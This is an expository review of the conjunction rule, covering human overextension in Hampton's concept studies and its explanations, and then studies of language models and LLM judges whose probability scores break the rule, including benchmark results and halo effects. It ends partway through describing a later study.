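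Judging whether Linda is a bank teller differs from the judgments Hampton studied because it concerns a fact about her, while whether a hammer is a weapon depends on how broadly the word "weapon" applies. A person who denies that chess is a sport and four weeks later accepts it as a sport which is a game may have used "sport" more loosely the second time. That explanation is weaker when people judge two statements about Linda side by side. A probability also has a right answer that doesn't depend on how people talk, whereas the use of a word is at least partly up to its users. Hampton treats his results as evidence about what such phrases mean to ordinary speakers.

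Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that people judge how probable something is by its representativeness, or how well it fits their picture of the case. Linda fits "feminist" well, "bank teller" badly, and "feminist bank teller" somewhere in between, which produces single overextension. Representativeness can also explain double overextension, as with the guppy, if an item can resemble the combined category more than it resembles either part. But representativeness alone doesn't predict when that will happen, which also requires an account of how people form their picture of the combined category.

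### Do people average?

The simplest explanation is that people average their membership ratings for the two categories. Hampton found that a formula based on the rescaled product of the two ratings explained about 94 per cent of the variation in ratings of the conjunction. Rescaling makes an item that is borderline for both categories borderline for the conjunction too, whereas the plain product of 0.5 and 0.5 is 0.25. Hampton suggests the geometric mean as the best approximation.

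Averaging lets strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another. Hampton gives the example of a person who wants a home within an hour of work with at least 80 square metres of floor space. A flat 30 minutes away with 70 square metres fails the second requirement, but the person might well take it.

In a later experiment, he showed people shapes halfway between an A and an H. Some were bright red and others a paler red, but everybody agreed that all of them were red. When people judged whether something was a "red H", a more typical red could make up for a poor match in shape. This can't happen under any t-norm, because when an item fully meets one criterion, its combined score must equal its score on the other. Only the shape should then have affected the judgment.

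Averaging can explain single overextension but not double overextension. The weapon and tool data are also a problem for it. Everyone called both the spear and the rifle weapons, and the rifle scored higher as a tool, 0.350 against 0.275. Any weighted average should therefore give the rifle the higher joint score, but the rifle got 0.500 and the spear got 0.718. A few changed answers could reverse the order of the tool scores, but the joint scores differ by about nine answers. The joint score seems to depend on something about spears and rifles that the two component scores don't measure.

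### Building a new prototype

Hampton proposes that people merge the two sets of features into a composite prototype. Suppose categories A and B have three features each, and an item belongs to a category if it has at least two of that category's features. The composite has six features, so having four should be enough. An item with all three A features and one B feature has four, so it belongs to the conjunction even though it doesn't belong to B.

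Pooling features in this way still can't produce a double overextension, because an item that fails both categories has at most one feature of each, or two of the six pooled features. The model also has to include two further steps, in which people drop features that conflict and add "emergent" features that belong to neither category alone.

The guppy shows how these steps work. Suppose the features of a pet are "warm", "cuddly" and "lives in a home", and those of a fish are "swims", "lives in a river or sea" and "caught for food". A guppy has only one feature from each list, so it fails both tests. To form the composite, people drop "warm" and "cuddly" because fish are neither, and "lives in a river or sea" and "caught for food" because pets don't live there and aren't caught for food. That leaves "lives in a home" and "swims", to which they add "lives in a tank" from general knowledge.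 The guppy has all three of these features.

Hampton found direct evidence for both steps. He asked separate groups to list the features of each category and of the conjunction, then had other people rate how important each feature was. "Pets which are birds" lost "cuddly" from pets and "fly south in winter" from birds, and gained "lives in cages" and "talks". A feature's importance to the categories predicted its importance to the conjunction, with a correlation of about 0.8.

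This is the most convincing of the psychological explanations, because it can account for both kinds of overextension and for differences between items with similar scores. It would also explain the tree house, which may be a poor match for most people's idea of a dwelling but an obvious match for a dwelling that is not a building. Its weakness is that emergent features come from general knowledge, and the model has no rule for predicting which ones will appear. If researchers are free enough to add features after seeing the data, the model could explain almost any double overextension.

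### Errors and misreadings

Other explanations attribute the effect to measurement or wording. According to noisy-sampling accounts, people estimate probabilities from remembered examples and misread some of them. If a true proportion is p and each example is misread with probability d, the expected estimate is p(1 − 2d) + d, which is closer to one half than p. People may make more errors with conjunctions because there is more to check. For example, if two components each have a true probability of 0.10 and their conjunction has a true probability of 0.08, error rates of 0.10 for the components and 0.15 for the conjunction give estimates of 0.18, 0.18 and 0.21. The conjunction's estimate is then higher than both components' estimates, which is a double overextension.

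The same arithmetic applies to yes/no answers if d is the chance that a person gives the wrong one. But as long as d is below one half, this kind of noise never moves a score across one half, so it can't explain why most people denied that a spear is a tool and most accepted it as a weapon and tool. For scores above one half, noise pulls the conjunction down, so it doesn't explain the razor either. Luck could, since the razor's excess is only about two answers. Noise can't explain the tree house at all, because it makes unanimity less likely.

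People may also understand the words differently from the experimenter. When "bank teller" appears next to "feminist bank teller", some may take it to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Under that reading their answer breaks no rule, because neither group contains the other. This is plausible for Linda, where people compare the statements directly, but less plausible for Hampton's participants, who judged the categories and the conjunction four weeks apart. Hampton also reports that a contrast between the categories did not cause the effect.

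The word "and" can also join two groups into a larger one, as in a "fruit and vegetables" aisle, where each item need only be one or the other. In *Conjunction and Negation of Natural Concepts*, broccoli scored 0.09 for "fruit", 1 for "vegetable" and 0.59 for "fruits and vegetables". It seems unlikely that so many people had come to think of broccoli as a fruit. If some of them read the phrase as "fruit or vegetable", that would easily explain double overextension too. In an earlier study of Hampton's, no one called a mushroom a fruit and half called it a vegetable, but 90 per cent accepted it as one or the other. This can't be the whole explanation, however, because "sports which are games" doesn't allow the "or" reading.

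### Quantum models

The physicist Diederik Aerts and his colleagues in Brussels respond by using a different probability theory, borrowed from the mathematics of quantum mechanics. They don't claim that quantum physics drives thought. *Concepts and Their Dynamics* (Aerts, Gabora and Sozzo, 2012) treats a concept as something whose state changes with context. When participants read a remark implying that a pet's owner was weird, they gave snakes and spiders very high scores as pets. In "pet fish", the word "fish" is the context that changes the state of "pet", and a guppy is typical of "pet" in that changed state.

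They concede that some fuzzy rule for "and" might account for the guppy example. They consider Hampton's membership scores stronger evidence, because no single classical probability model can reproduce scores that are higher for a combined category than for one of its parts.

The key addition is a term called interference. In the model from *Quantum Structure in Cognition*, each concept is a vector, and the combined concept is the sum of the two, rescaled. Probabilities come from squared lengths, and squaring a sum produces a cross term, just as (p + q)² contains 2pq. With component scores a and b, the joint score is

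(a + b) / 2 + I

where I is the interference and can be positive or negative. The razor's component scores average 0.70 and its joint score is 0.825, so I must be 0.125. A fuller version mixes this formula with a second one, which in the simplest case multiplies a and b. Aerts, Sozzo and Veloz (2015), in *Quantum Structure of Negation and Conjunction in Human Thought*, call the two parts "emergent" and "logical" reasoning.

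Such a model is so flexible that a good fit to three numbers is only weak evidence for it. Interference can take a different value for every item, as long as its size exceeds neither √(ab) nor √((1 − a)(1 − b)). For the razor, the limit is about 0.29, so the first formula alone could have fitted any joint score from 0.41 to 0.99. The mixing weight adds more freedom.

Aerts and colleagues answer this by testing one model against more kinds of judgments. In the 2015 study, 40 colleagues and friends of the researchers judged items from four pairs of categories. For each pair, a single model had to account for all four conjunctions, with each category either negated or not. The departure from classical probability was nearly the same size for every pair and close to what an average quantum model predicts. The researchers take this as strong support for emergent reasoning.

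That is a better test, but plain averaging also predicts a constant departure. If people average, "A and B" scores (a + b) / 2 and "A and not B" scores (a + 1 − b) / 2. The two add up to a + 0.5, but under classical probability they should add up to a. The excess is 0.5 for every item and every pair, without any interference. The constant departure is good evidence against classical probability, but it doesn't favour the quantum model over averaging.

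*Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (Tull and Ozawa, 2026) agrees that these effects rule out the standard classical models, in which answering a question leaves the state of mind unchanged. But it proves that if answering can change that state, a classical model can reproduce essentially any data from questions asked in sequence. Ruling out all classical models would require data from joint decisions that violate a Bell inequality, a limit physicists use to test for quantum effects. Quantum models may still be convenient, since the simpler ones need fewer parameters, but overextension alone gives no reason to think that explaining people's judgments requires them.

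### Stone lions and fake guns

All of these explanations depend on the phrase meaning "A and B", but many phrases don't mean that. A green shirt is both green and a shirt, so "green shirt" is intersective, meaning that it picks out the overlap of two categories. But a stone lion isn't a lion, and a fake gun isn't a gun. A person who accepts a film prop as a "fake gun" but not as a "gun" has made no mistake, and a classifier that scores the prop at 0.95 for "fake gun" and 0.05 for "gun" has not broken the conjunction rule.

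Hampton describes several ways a phrase can fail to be intersective. Words such as "fake", "former" and "alleged" can cancel the noun they modify. Words for materials often do the same, as in "wooden horse" or "chocolate egg", where the noun refers only to a shape. In "traffic cop", the first noun names what the officer deals with, and the listener has to supply the connection. "Criminal lawyer" is intersective only when it means a lawyer who is a criminal.

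Some adjectives get their meaning from the noun they modify. A large ant is large only for an ant, so someone can consistently answer no to "Is this large?" and yes to "Is this a large ant?" Similarly, a good violinist need not be a good person.

A test for conjunction failure should therefore use a compound question to which "yes" implies "yes" to each component question, as people will understand those questions. Hampton's "a tool that is also a weapon" does this more reliably than "weapon tool" would. Some cases remain borderline because people disagree about when a word is being used loosely. For example, someone who counts a chocolate egg as an egg because of its shape will treat "chocolate egg" as an ordinary conjunction, so the rule applies for that person.

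## Do language models break the conjunction rule?

Researchers have tested language models on the conjunction rule in two ways. In a choice test, the model reads "A" and "A and B" side by side and picks the one it judges more probable, as people are asked to do in the Linda problem. In a scoring test, the model estimates the probabilities of A, B and "A and B" in response to separate questions, and the researcher compares the three numbers.

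Choice tests are easy to run, but they can't measure overextension. A model that picks "A and B" over A has ranked the conjunction above A, but the test doesn't compare the conjunction with B, so the error could be a single or a double overextension. The test also doesn't measure the size of the error. Decision models return a probability for each option, but this is the probability of choosing the option, not the probability that the statement is true. If a model gives 0.03 to "bank teller" and 0.97 to "bank teller and activist", these add up to 1 because the model has to divide its probability between the two options. The probabilities that the statements are true need not add up to 1, because both statements can be true. As with people, some errors may also come from reading "bank teller" as "bank teller but not activist".

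A classifier that answers a policy question is usually not given a competing statement to compare, so scoring tests are closer to how operators use classifiers.

### Choosing between "A" and "A and B"

The Linda problem is famous, so a model may have learned the right answer from its training data. To get around this, Suri and colleagues wrote a variant for GPT-3.5. A woman with long hair and a colourful coat sits reading in the corner of a café, and the model must say whether she is more likely to be an artist or an artist who likes to read. *Meaningless is better* (Chadimová, Jurášek and Kliegr, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 2 on this variant, 20 times each. None of the 80 answers was correct. The models picked the artist who likes to read in 61 answers, and Gemini declined to choose in the other 19.

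This result is less serious than it looks, because a woman who sits reading in a café very probably likes to read, so the two statements are almost equally probable. The longer one still can't be more probable, but a tiny error can make a model prefer it. GPT-4 explained its choice in roughly this way.

Chadimová and colleagues then replaced the meaningful words with meaningless codes and asked the models to choose between "X is b321" and a longer statement that added a second code. The models still picked the longer statement in 53 of 80 answers. Representativeness is a poor explanation for this, because a meaningless code has no typical example for the description to resemble, although the prompt did hint that the codes might be linked to the description. Some models justified their choice by saying the longer statement was more specific or more cohesive.

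The details of the prompt mattered a great deal. When the codes came with short neutral descriptions, GPT-4 was right 10 times out of 10 and Gemini was never right. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 was right once and Gemini 10 times, so a result from one wording is weak evidence about a model. Chadimová and colleagues also report that models that reason step by step before answering were less prone to the error. The four models in this experiment are now several generations old.

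Imperatrice and colleagues ran a more recent choice test on Jev 1.13.0 in late September and early October 2026. In their original item, which follows the Linda problem, the model must choose which is more likely, that a person holds a certain occupation or that the person holds that occupation and belongs to an activist group. An edited version keeps this structure. Jev answered each version 500 times, 250 with each order of the options.

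Jev was right all 500 times on the original item and wrong all 500 times on the edited one. Reversing the options changed the probabilities slightly but never the answer. On the original item, the correct option had a mean probability of 93.6 per cent when it came first and 86.5 per cent when it came second. On the edited item, the figures were 2.9 and 2.2 per cent. Jev's confidence in the wrong answers averaged about 95 per cent, so sending low-confidence answers to a human reviewer wouldn't have caught them.

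The obvious explanation is that Jev's training data contained the original item. Imperatrice and colleagues say their results don't establish this, but they conclude that good results on familiar test items may overstate how well a model handles new ones.

To find out whether the edited item was a fluke, the researchers wrote 30 more scenarios that varied in subject, wording, grammatical quality, language and the plausibility of the added event. Jev answered each one 500 times and was wrong in 53.96 per cent of the 15,000 answers. It was right every time in eleven scenarios, wrong every time in nine, and right in about 28 per cent of its answers in the remaining ten. This pattern shows that Jev wasn't guessing, even though its overall error rate was close to chance.

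The order of the options mattered more here than in the first two items. Jev was right 39.8 per cent of the time when the conjunction came first and 52.3 per cent when it came second. In two scenarios, reversing the order changed Jev's answers from always wrong to always right. A developer who tested only the favourable order would have found no problem in either scenario.

The 15,000 answers are much weaker evidence than they seem, because they come from only 30 scenarios, each asked 500 times. Repeating a question shows how stable Jev's answer is, not how often Jev would fail on other questions. If the 30 scenarios were a random sample from some larger set, the error rate would have a standard error of up to nine percentage points. They aren't a random sample, since the researchers chose how much odd grammar and how many implausible additions to include, and a different mix could give a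 quite different average. The study also covers only one version of one model, and the answers to the original and edited items come from separate runs. The study shows that Jev breaks the rule on many ordinary questions, but 54 per cent isn't an estimate of how often a classifier built on Jev would do so.

### Averages that hide the failure

In an early scoring test, *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 about 24 pairs of events, half about the weather in England and half about politics and society. They used separate prompts to ask for the probability of each event, of both, of either, and of one without the other.

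Zhu and Griffiths combined these answers into sums that should equal zero. In one, they added the probabilities of A and B and subtracted those of "A and B" and "A or B". In another, they added the probability of A to that of "B and not A" and subtracted that of "A or B". In earlier experiments with people, sums with as many added terms as subtracted ones averaged close to zero, while sums with more added terms came out above zero. The language models showed the same pattern. Larger models came closer to zero than smaller ones from the same company, but none was fully coherent.

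The explanation that Zhu and Griffiths favour, the Bayesian Sampler, comes from research on people. A judge draws N mental samples of an event and combines them with a prior belief centred on one half, whose strength is β. If the underlying probability is θ, the average judgment is

(N × θ + β) / (N + 2β)

Like the noisy-sampling account of human errors, this formula pulls answers towards one half. Each answer includes an added constant, β / (N + 2β), which is 0.10 when N = 8 and β = 1. These constants cancel in a sum that adds two answers and subtracts two, but one remains in a sum that adds two and subtracts one.

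On average, the two accounts give the same results, and Zhu and Griffiths concede that the models' answers fit both. They prefer the Bayesian version because of a mathematical parallel between next-word prediction and Bayesian inference. They acknowledge that the parallel requires an assumption about the order of the data that may not strictly hold for the tokens a language model reads.

The formula keeps scores in order if N and β are the same for every question. Overextension on average therefore requires larger errors for conjunctions, as it does with noisy sampling, but individual answers could still break the rule by chance.

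Zhu and Griffiths collected the scores needed to count overextensions, but they report averages of the sums instead. Those averages can be zero, as probability theory requires, even when the conjunction rule fails. For the made-up item with scores of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.55, a model that gave 0.30 to "weapons or fiction" would make the first sum zero, although the joint score of 0.55 exceeds both component scores.

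### Pass rates in JevBench

Feng tests the conjunction rule directly, as one of 50 laws of probability and choice in JevBench. The benchmark has 240 synthetic cases from 12 fields, such as customer support, legal contracts and content moderation. Each case has a text and 8 to 12 questions about it. In a customer-support case, for example, a model answers "Is a feature failing?" and "Did the customer change their configuration?", and then a question about whether both are true. The model passes if its joint score is no more than 0.05 above the lower of the two component scores. In Feng's example, the component scores are 0.60 and 0.70 and the joint score is 0.66, so the model fails because the difference is 0.06.

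The 21 models are openly released decision models that use the same request format as Jev. They range from 48 million to 9.7 billion parameters, which makes even the largest small by the standards of current chatbots. Feng didn't test Jev itself or any general-purpose language model. The main results use a subset of the benchmark with 24 tests of each law, or 504 tests across all 21 models. These are the pass rates for the laws that involve conjunctions:

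| Law | Requirement | Mean | Worst model | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-part upper bound | "A and B" scores no higher than A or B | 54.8% | 25.0% | 87.5% |
| Many-part upper bound | "All of these" scores no higher than any one of them | 35.5% | 4.2% | 66.7% |
| Many-part lower bound | "All of these" isn't too low for its parts | 98.6% | 91.7% | 100% |
| Inclusion–exclusion | "A and B" plus "A or B" equals A plus B | 46.0% | 0% | 79.2% |
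| Four-way choice | Totals for A and B match the separate answers | 35.5% | 0% | 75.0% |

The average model gave a conjunction of two criteria a score more than 0.05 too high in 45 per cent of tests. With three or more criteria, the failure rate rose to 64 per cent. No model passed every test of either upper bound.

A model that answered each question with a random number between 0 and 1 would pass the two-part test about 38 per cent of the time and a three-part test about 30 per cent. The average real model did better than this on two criteria, but only slightly better on three or more. The worst model passed only 6 of the 24 two-part tests, fewer than the 9 expected from random numbers, though with so few tests the difference could be luck.

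Failures may become more common with more criteria because the joint score shouldn't exceed the lowest score on any single criterion, and each added criterion can reduce that limit. If a model forms something like an average impression of how well the text fits, one badly failed criterion out of five will hardly affect the joint score, even though it sets the limit. Feng doesn't test this explanation, and random errors would also make the joint score more likely to exceed the limit as criteria are added.

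The near-perfect result for the lower bound means little because in 84 per cent of those tests, the component scores were so low that the bound was zero or less, and no joint score could fall below it. JevBench therefore gives much better evidence about joint scores that are too high than about ones that are too low.

The models did better on other tests of the same logic. The conjunction rule is one case of the broader law that a stronger claim can't be more probable than a weaker claim that follows from it. When the stronger and weaker claims were two versions of one statement, the models passed 83.5 per cent of tests. On tests using "all", "at least two" and "at least one", they passed 92.1 per cent. The models seem to have more trouble with joining separate conditions than with the broader law, although the questions differed in other ways too.

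Random variation between runs can't explain the failures, because each model gave identical answers when Feng sent the same request three times. Sensitivity to wording could explain some of them, because a compound question is worded differently from its parts. Paraphrasing a question without changing its meaning moved the answer by more than 0.05 in about 19 per cent of tests. But the two-part bound failed more than twice as often, even though it counts only errors in one direction.

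### Two weaker checks on the joint score

Inclusion–exclusion has a lower pass rate than the two-part upper bound, but the two rates aren't directly comparable. Inclusion–exclusion combines four answers, whose errors can add up, and it counts deviations in both directions. An item can also satisfy it despite an overextension, as the made-up item with 0.30 for "weapons or fiction" shows, so Feng uses it alongside the upper bound. For two criteria, a model that satisfies both tests exactly also respects the lower bound on "and" and both bounds on "or".

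The four-way choice is one question with four options. For the weapons example, these would be "weapons fiction", "weapons but not fiction", "fiction but not weapons" and "neither". The total for weapons is the sum of the first two, so a conjunction failure is impossible within this question.

The model can still contradict its answers to other questions. Suppose it gives the four options 0.30, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.35. The first two concern weapons and total 0.55. If the model scores "concerns weapons" at 0.45 when asked separately, the two answers differ by 0.10 and the model fails the test. The models passed only 35.5 per cent of these tests. An operator who switches to the four-way question would get a coherent set of probabilities, but they may not match the component scores the system used before.

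The models Feng tested were also inconsistent when a statement contained "not". Feng asked whether "A and B" holds and whether it is false that both hold, then checked whether the two answers added up to 1. The models passed 13.7 per cent of these tests on average. They passed 39.5 per cent when Feng compared "not both A and B" with "not A, or not B", which mean the same thing. A policy that allows a message unless it meets both criteria could therefore give different results depending on how it is worded.

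### Which models did best?

Feng groups the conjunction bounds with other tests of logical order, such as bounds on "or" and on "at least two of these". On this group of ten laws, Open-Jev-9B and Bespoke-Nimble-9B tied for the highest score, 87.1 out of 100. CLM, which compares texts and answers using numerical embeddings, scored lowest, at 49.6. Decider-4b scored 78.8, and the smaller decider-2b scored 67.1. Across all 21 models, those with more parameters tended to have higher overall coherence, but the correlation was only moderate, at 0.48.

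A model's accuracy was a poor predictor of its logical-order score. OneJev-4B had the highest accuracy, 89.2 per cent, but scored 71.2 for logical order. The tiny jevhome-E had an accuracy of only 55.8 per cent but scored 84.2.

Feng gives no separate results for content moderation, the field closest to safety classification. The subset has only two tests of each law per field. Even the full benchmark has just 20 content-moderation cases, which Feng judges too few to compare a model's performance across fields. All the cases are synthetic and in English, and the moderation texts describe policy violations without quoting abusive language, so real messages could be harder or easier.

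### Why a model that ignores the text scores 89.4

Feng's dummy model, which spreads its probability evenly over the permitted answers, passes every test in the table. It gives 0.5 to A, 0.5 to B and 0.5 to "A and B", so the joint score never exceeds a component score. Inclusion–exclusion also holds, because the scores for A and B add up to 1, and so do the scores for "A and B" and "A or B". In the four-way choice, each option gets 0.25, so A and B each total 0.5, as they do in the separate questions.

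JevBench sorts its 50 laws into five groups and averages the group scores. The dummy model scores 100 in four of the groups. These check that answers stay the same when a question is reworded, that answers don't depend on other questions in the request, that probabilities are in the right logical order, and that removing an option keeps the probabilities of the others in proportion. All of these hold when every answer is equally probable.

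The remaining group tests whether probabilities add up correctly, and the dummy model passes 8 of its 17 laws, or 47.1 per cent. Suppose a question has four options and Feng merges two of them. The merged option should get 0.25 + 0.25, or 0.50, but the dummy model gives each of the three resulting options one third, so it misses by 0.17. Averaging 47.1 per cent with the other four groups' scores of 100 per cent gives 89.4 per cent.

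The dummy model shows a weakness in any test of the conjunction rule that uses a fixed tolerance. A real model's result can improve if all its scores move closer to one half. Developers do this by raising the temperature, a setting that divides the log-odds of a yes/no answer by a chosen number. Dividing by 4 turns the made-up item's scores of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.55 into 0.487, 0.475 and 0.513. The item now passes, because the joint score is only 0.038 above the lower component score, which is within Feng's tolerance. But a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 still rejects the item on each criterion separately and accepts it on the two together.

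For this reason, Feng reports accuracy and the Brier score alongside coherence. The Brier score measures the squared distance between the probabilities and the correct answers, so lower is better. The dummy model scores 0.602, while the real models range from 0.145 to 0.541. Moving scores closer to one half can improve the Brier score of an overconfident model, but moving them too far makes it worse.

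The choice of 0.05 has little effect on the overall ranking. Feng found that the order of the models barely changed for tolerances from 0.03 to 0.10. But the average overall score rose from 62.0 at a tolerance of 0.02 to 71.7 at 0.05 and 79.6 at 0.10, so the pass rate of 54.8 per cent for the two-part bound is meaningful only together with the tolerance.

### Evidence from negation and disjunction

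Li and colleagues' September 2026 coherence study of Jev and Qwen3.8-27B tests negation, disjunction and monotonicity but not conjunction. Its 160 items can't test an ordinary conjunction because exactly one of three labels applies to each item, so the probability that two apply together is zero. The study is still useful here because it separates real incoherence from random variation between runs and shows that the way researchers obtain a probability can change the result.

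Li and colleagues sent Jev every question twice, and the two answers differed by 0.012 on average. They used these differences to estimate how incoherent a perfectly coherent model would look if it had the same random variation. For each statement and its negation, they added the changes in the two answers from the first run to the second, took the absolute value, and divided by √2 because a difference between two noisy runs varies more than a single run does. The average was 0.013.

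The sum of Jev's probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, about five times this noise floor. Averaging the two runs only reduced the difference to 0.063. For Qwen, the difference was 0.293 when the researchers read the probability from the first token and 0.122 when they asked the model to write its probabilities down. On average, the first-token probabilities added up to less than 1 and the written ones to more than 1. Anyone reporting how much a language model breaks the conjunction rule would therefore also need to specify how they obtained the scores.

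Monotonicity is the closest thing in the study to the conjunction rule. A label that is "neutral" is also "neutral or contradiction" and "not entailment", so "neutral" can't be more probable than either. Jev broke this rule by more than 0.05 in 8.4 per cent of checks, and Qwen's first-token probabilities did so in 14.5 per cent. Feng found a rate of 45 per cent for two-part conjunctions, but with different models and materials, so the lower rates here don't show that Jev handles conjunctions better.

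The results also allow a rough test of the sampling explanation on newer models. Exactly one of three labels applies, so the probabilities should average one third for single labels and two thirds for "either of these two" statements. Jev's averages were 0.380 and 0.624, which are too close to one half by nearly the same amount, as the formula predicts. But Jev's negated statements, which should also average two thirds, averaged 0.674, while the formula predicts about 0.62. Qwen's first-token probabilities were too low for all three kinds of statement, including the single labels, for which the formula predicts values that are too high. A general pull towards one half can't be the whole explanation for either model.

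Jev's scores for a statement and its negation were most inconsistent when it was least certain. The inconsistency averaged 0.142 when the statement's score was within 0.2 of 0.5, and 0.018 when it was at least 0.4 away. If conjunctions behave the same way, failures will cluster around the usual threshold of 0.5, where a small error can change a verdict. Qwen's first-token answers did not become more consistent as confidence rose.

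Li and colleagues ran Qwen with its reasoning mode switched off and point out that larger or reasoning models may do better. They cite a 2026 comparison of humans and GPT-5 by Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, in which GPT-5's probabilities for a statement and its negation added up almost exactly to 1. This is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out overextension. A model could give 0.45 to weapons and 0.55 to not weapons, 0.40 to fiction and 0.60 to not fiction, and 0.55 to both and 0.45 to not both. Each pair adds up to 1, but the joint score is still higher than both component scores.

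### Single or double overextension?

None of these studies reports separate rates for single and double overextension. The choice tests lack a score for one of the two criteria, Zhu and Griffiths report only averages, and Li and colleagues didn't ask about conjunctions. Feng measured overextension directly in 21 models and found it in 45 per cent of tests, but this figure combines the two kinds because JevBench compares the joint score only with the lower component score. Double overextension could therefore occur in very few tests or in close to 45 per cent of them.

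Subtracting the higher component score from the joint score would separate single from double overextensions and help explain the failures. For example, frequent double overextensions would rule out averaging, because an average can't exceed the higher component score. If the three scores were unrelated random numbers, the joint score would be equally likely to be the highest, middle or lowest, so half of all overextensions would be double. In Hampton's data on people, double overextensions were much rarer than that.

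A separate rate for double overextension still wouldn't measure how often a classifier rejects an item on each criterion but accepts it as meeting both, because that also depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a classifier that scores an item 0.48 and 0.49 on the two criteria and 0.52 on both together makes this error. The scores still pass Feng's test, because the joint score is only 0.04 above the lower component score.

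## What changes when an LLM judge weighs several criteria at once?

LLM judges often receive a whole rubric in one prompt, so they read every criterion before giving a first verdict. People who rate several qualities at once tend to let one judgment influence the rest. The psychologist Edward Thorndike called this the halo effect in 1920, after studying how army officers rated their men. Ratings for physique, intelligence, leadership and character correlated more closely than he thought the qualities themselves could. Officers impressed by a man's physique seemed to credit him with intelligence and character too.

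A halo could raise an LLM judge's joint verdict if strong evidence for one criterion also counts towards the other. For example, a model might score a text at 0.95 for weapons and 0.30 for fiction in separate requests. If the strong match on weapons raises the fiction score to 0.60 when the model considers both criteria together, the minimum rule gives a joint score of 0.60 instead of 0.30, and the text passes a threshold of 0.5. This is a single overextension, because the joint score is higher than the separate score for fiction but lower than the one for weapons.

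A halo that only pulls two scores towards each other can't produce a double overextension, for the same reason that an average can't, but a halo that makes the model count the same evidence twice can. Suppose a text contains one clue that it concerns weapons and one clue that it is fiction. Without the clues, the model would give each criterion odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 0.20. Each clue triples the odds of its own criterion, so both component scores are 0.43. If the model counts both clues towards both criteria when it judges them together, the odds become 9 to 4, a probability of 0.69 for each. The minimum rule then gives the conjunction a score of 0.69, so the model would admit a text that it rejects on each criterion alone. The example shows only that a halo could cause this failure.

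### One verdict per criterion or one verdict on both

When a judge reads several criteria in one request, a halo effect shows up differently depending on whether the judge returns a verdict on each criterion or a single verdict on whether all of them are met.

If the judge returns a separate verdict for each criterion and a fixed rule combines them, the combined result always agrees with the verdicts, but one criterion can still affect the score for the other. In the first example, the shared request gives 0.95 for weapons and 0.60 for fiction, and the minimum rule gives 0.60 for the two together. These scores obey the conjunction rule, so they don't reveal the halo. The operator can find it only by asking about fiction in a separate request, where the score drops to 0.30.

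If the judge returns a single verdict, the operator needs separate requests to check for conjunction failures. Most studies of LLM judges test judges that return one verdict per criterion. These studies can show whether the criteria influence each other, but they don't measure overextension.

### How strong is the halo in LLM judges?

Essays that are good in one way are often good in others, so a judge whose scores for different traits rise and fall together may be right. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of 12 LLM judges that scored essays, therefore examines residuals, the differences between a judge's scores and those a statistical model predicted. If a judge's residuals for different traits are correlated, the judge is being generous or harsh to the essay as a whole.

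The LLM judges' correlations averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Trained human raters had correlations between 0.00 and 0.07 on one set of essays, while the human group with the stronger halo effect had a correlation of 0.26. The average LLM judge therefore showed about as strong a halo effect as that second group.

A further comparison in the audit reversed the result, with human raters showing a stronger halo than the LLM judges. On the essay set where the two raters had shown almost no halo, they now had values of 0.36 and 0.47, against a median of 0.19 for the judges. On a second set, the raters had 0.53 and 0.59, and the judges had a median of 0.37. Such large changes for the same essay set mean that whether people or LLM judges show the stronger halo depends heavily on how researchers calculate it. The audit is good evidence that LLM judges have a halo, but not that it is stronger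 than people's.

### Multi-Crit

These correlations don't show whether judging several criteria in one request makes the halo worse. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested this with judges that compare two responses to a question about an image. The benchmark has 425 prompts and 1,425 human judgments of which response is better on a single criterion. The criteria include completeness, creativity and factual accuracy for open-ended tasks such as captioning, and logic and conciseness for reasoning tasks such as mathematics. The annotators judged one criterion at a time.

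In the standard runs, the judge assessed each criterion in a separate request. Xiong and colleagues then gave four models all the criteria in one request and told them to analyse each one independently, and the models still returned a verdict on each. The table shows the resulting changes in percentage points. "Trade-offs" covers only prompts where people preferred one response on one criterion and the other response on another. It measures how often the judge also split its preferences on at least one such pair of criteria.

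| Model | Accuracy, open-ended | Accuracy, reasoning | Trade-offs, open-ended | Trade-offs, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −4.66 | −6.64 | −27.19 | −25.68 |
| GPT-5 | +1.92 | +2.17 | −1.94 | +3.67 |
| o4-mini | −0.85 | −5.24 | −5.82 | −6.43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +3.39 | −2.10 | −3.88 | −19.05 |

GPT-4o lost accuracy on both open-ended and reasoning prompts, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost it mainly on reasoning, and GPT-5 improved on both. Trade-offs fell in seven of the eight comparisons, which is what a halo effect would produce. Some of the accuracy changes are too small to mean much, such as GPT-5's gain of 3.67 points, which is four of the 109 reasoning prompts. GPT-4o's losses are much harder to dismiss, at 56 of 206 open-ended prompts and 28 of 109 reasoning prompts.

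One of o4-mini's judgments shows how one criterion can influence the verdict on another. A user had asked for the age of a man in a picture, as a single ten-year bracket, and a description of his hair. The first response said "30s" but mentioned period clothing that wasn't in the picture. The second gave an age range that straddled two decades but invented nothing. When o4-mini judged each criterion in a separate request, it preferred the first response for completeness and the second for factual accuracy, as the annotators did. When it judged both in the same request, it preferred the first response for both. It justified its verdict on factual accuracy by noting that the second response had broken the instruction about the age bracket, which is a fault in completeness.

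Xiong and colleagues attribute such cases to how language models generate text. Each new token depends on the text before it, so after a model explains why the first response is better on one criterion, its judgment on the next criterion depends partly on that explanation. The explanation stays in the context even if the model is told to keep the criteria separate.

A halo can improve some of a judge's results. With all the criteria in one request, o4-mini got every criterion right on 36.8 per cent of open-ended prompts, up from 32.8 per cent, although its average accuracy fell slightly. People preferred the same response on every criterion for 93 of the 299 open-ended prompts. On these prompts, a judge that gives the same answer throughout is either completely right or completely wrong, so a halo can increase the number of perfect results. A test set in which weapons texts are usually fiction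 could also make a halo look like an improvement.

### A larger comparison with newer judges

Rao and Callison-Burch found much smaller effects in a September 2026 study, which they later updated. They used 5,003 text-criterion pairs from 1,021 texts in nine panels, which are samples from benchmarks with human labels. Three inexpensive LLM judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) first judged one criterion per request. Eight days later, they judged the whole rubric in one request, again giving a verdict on each criterion.

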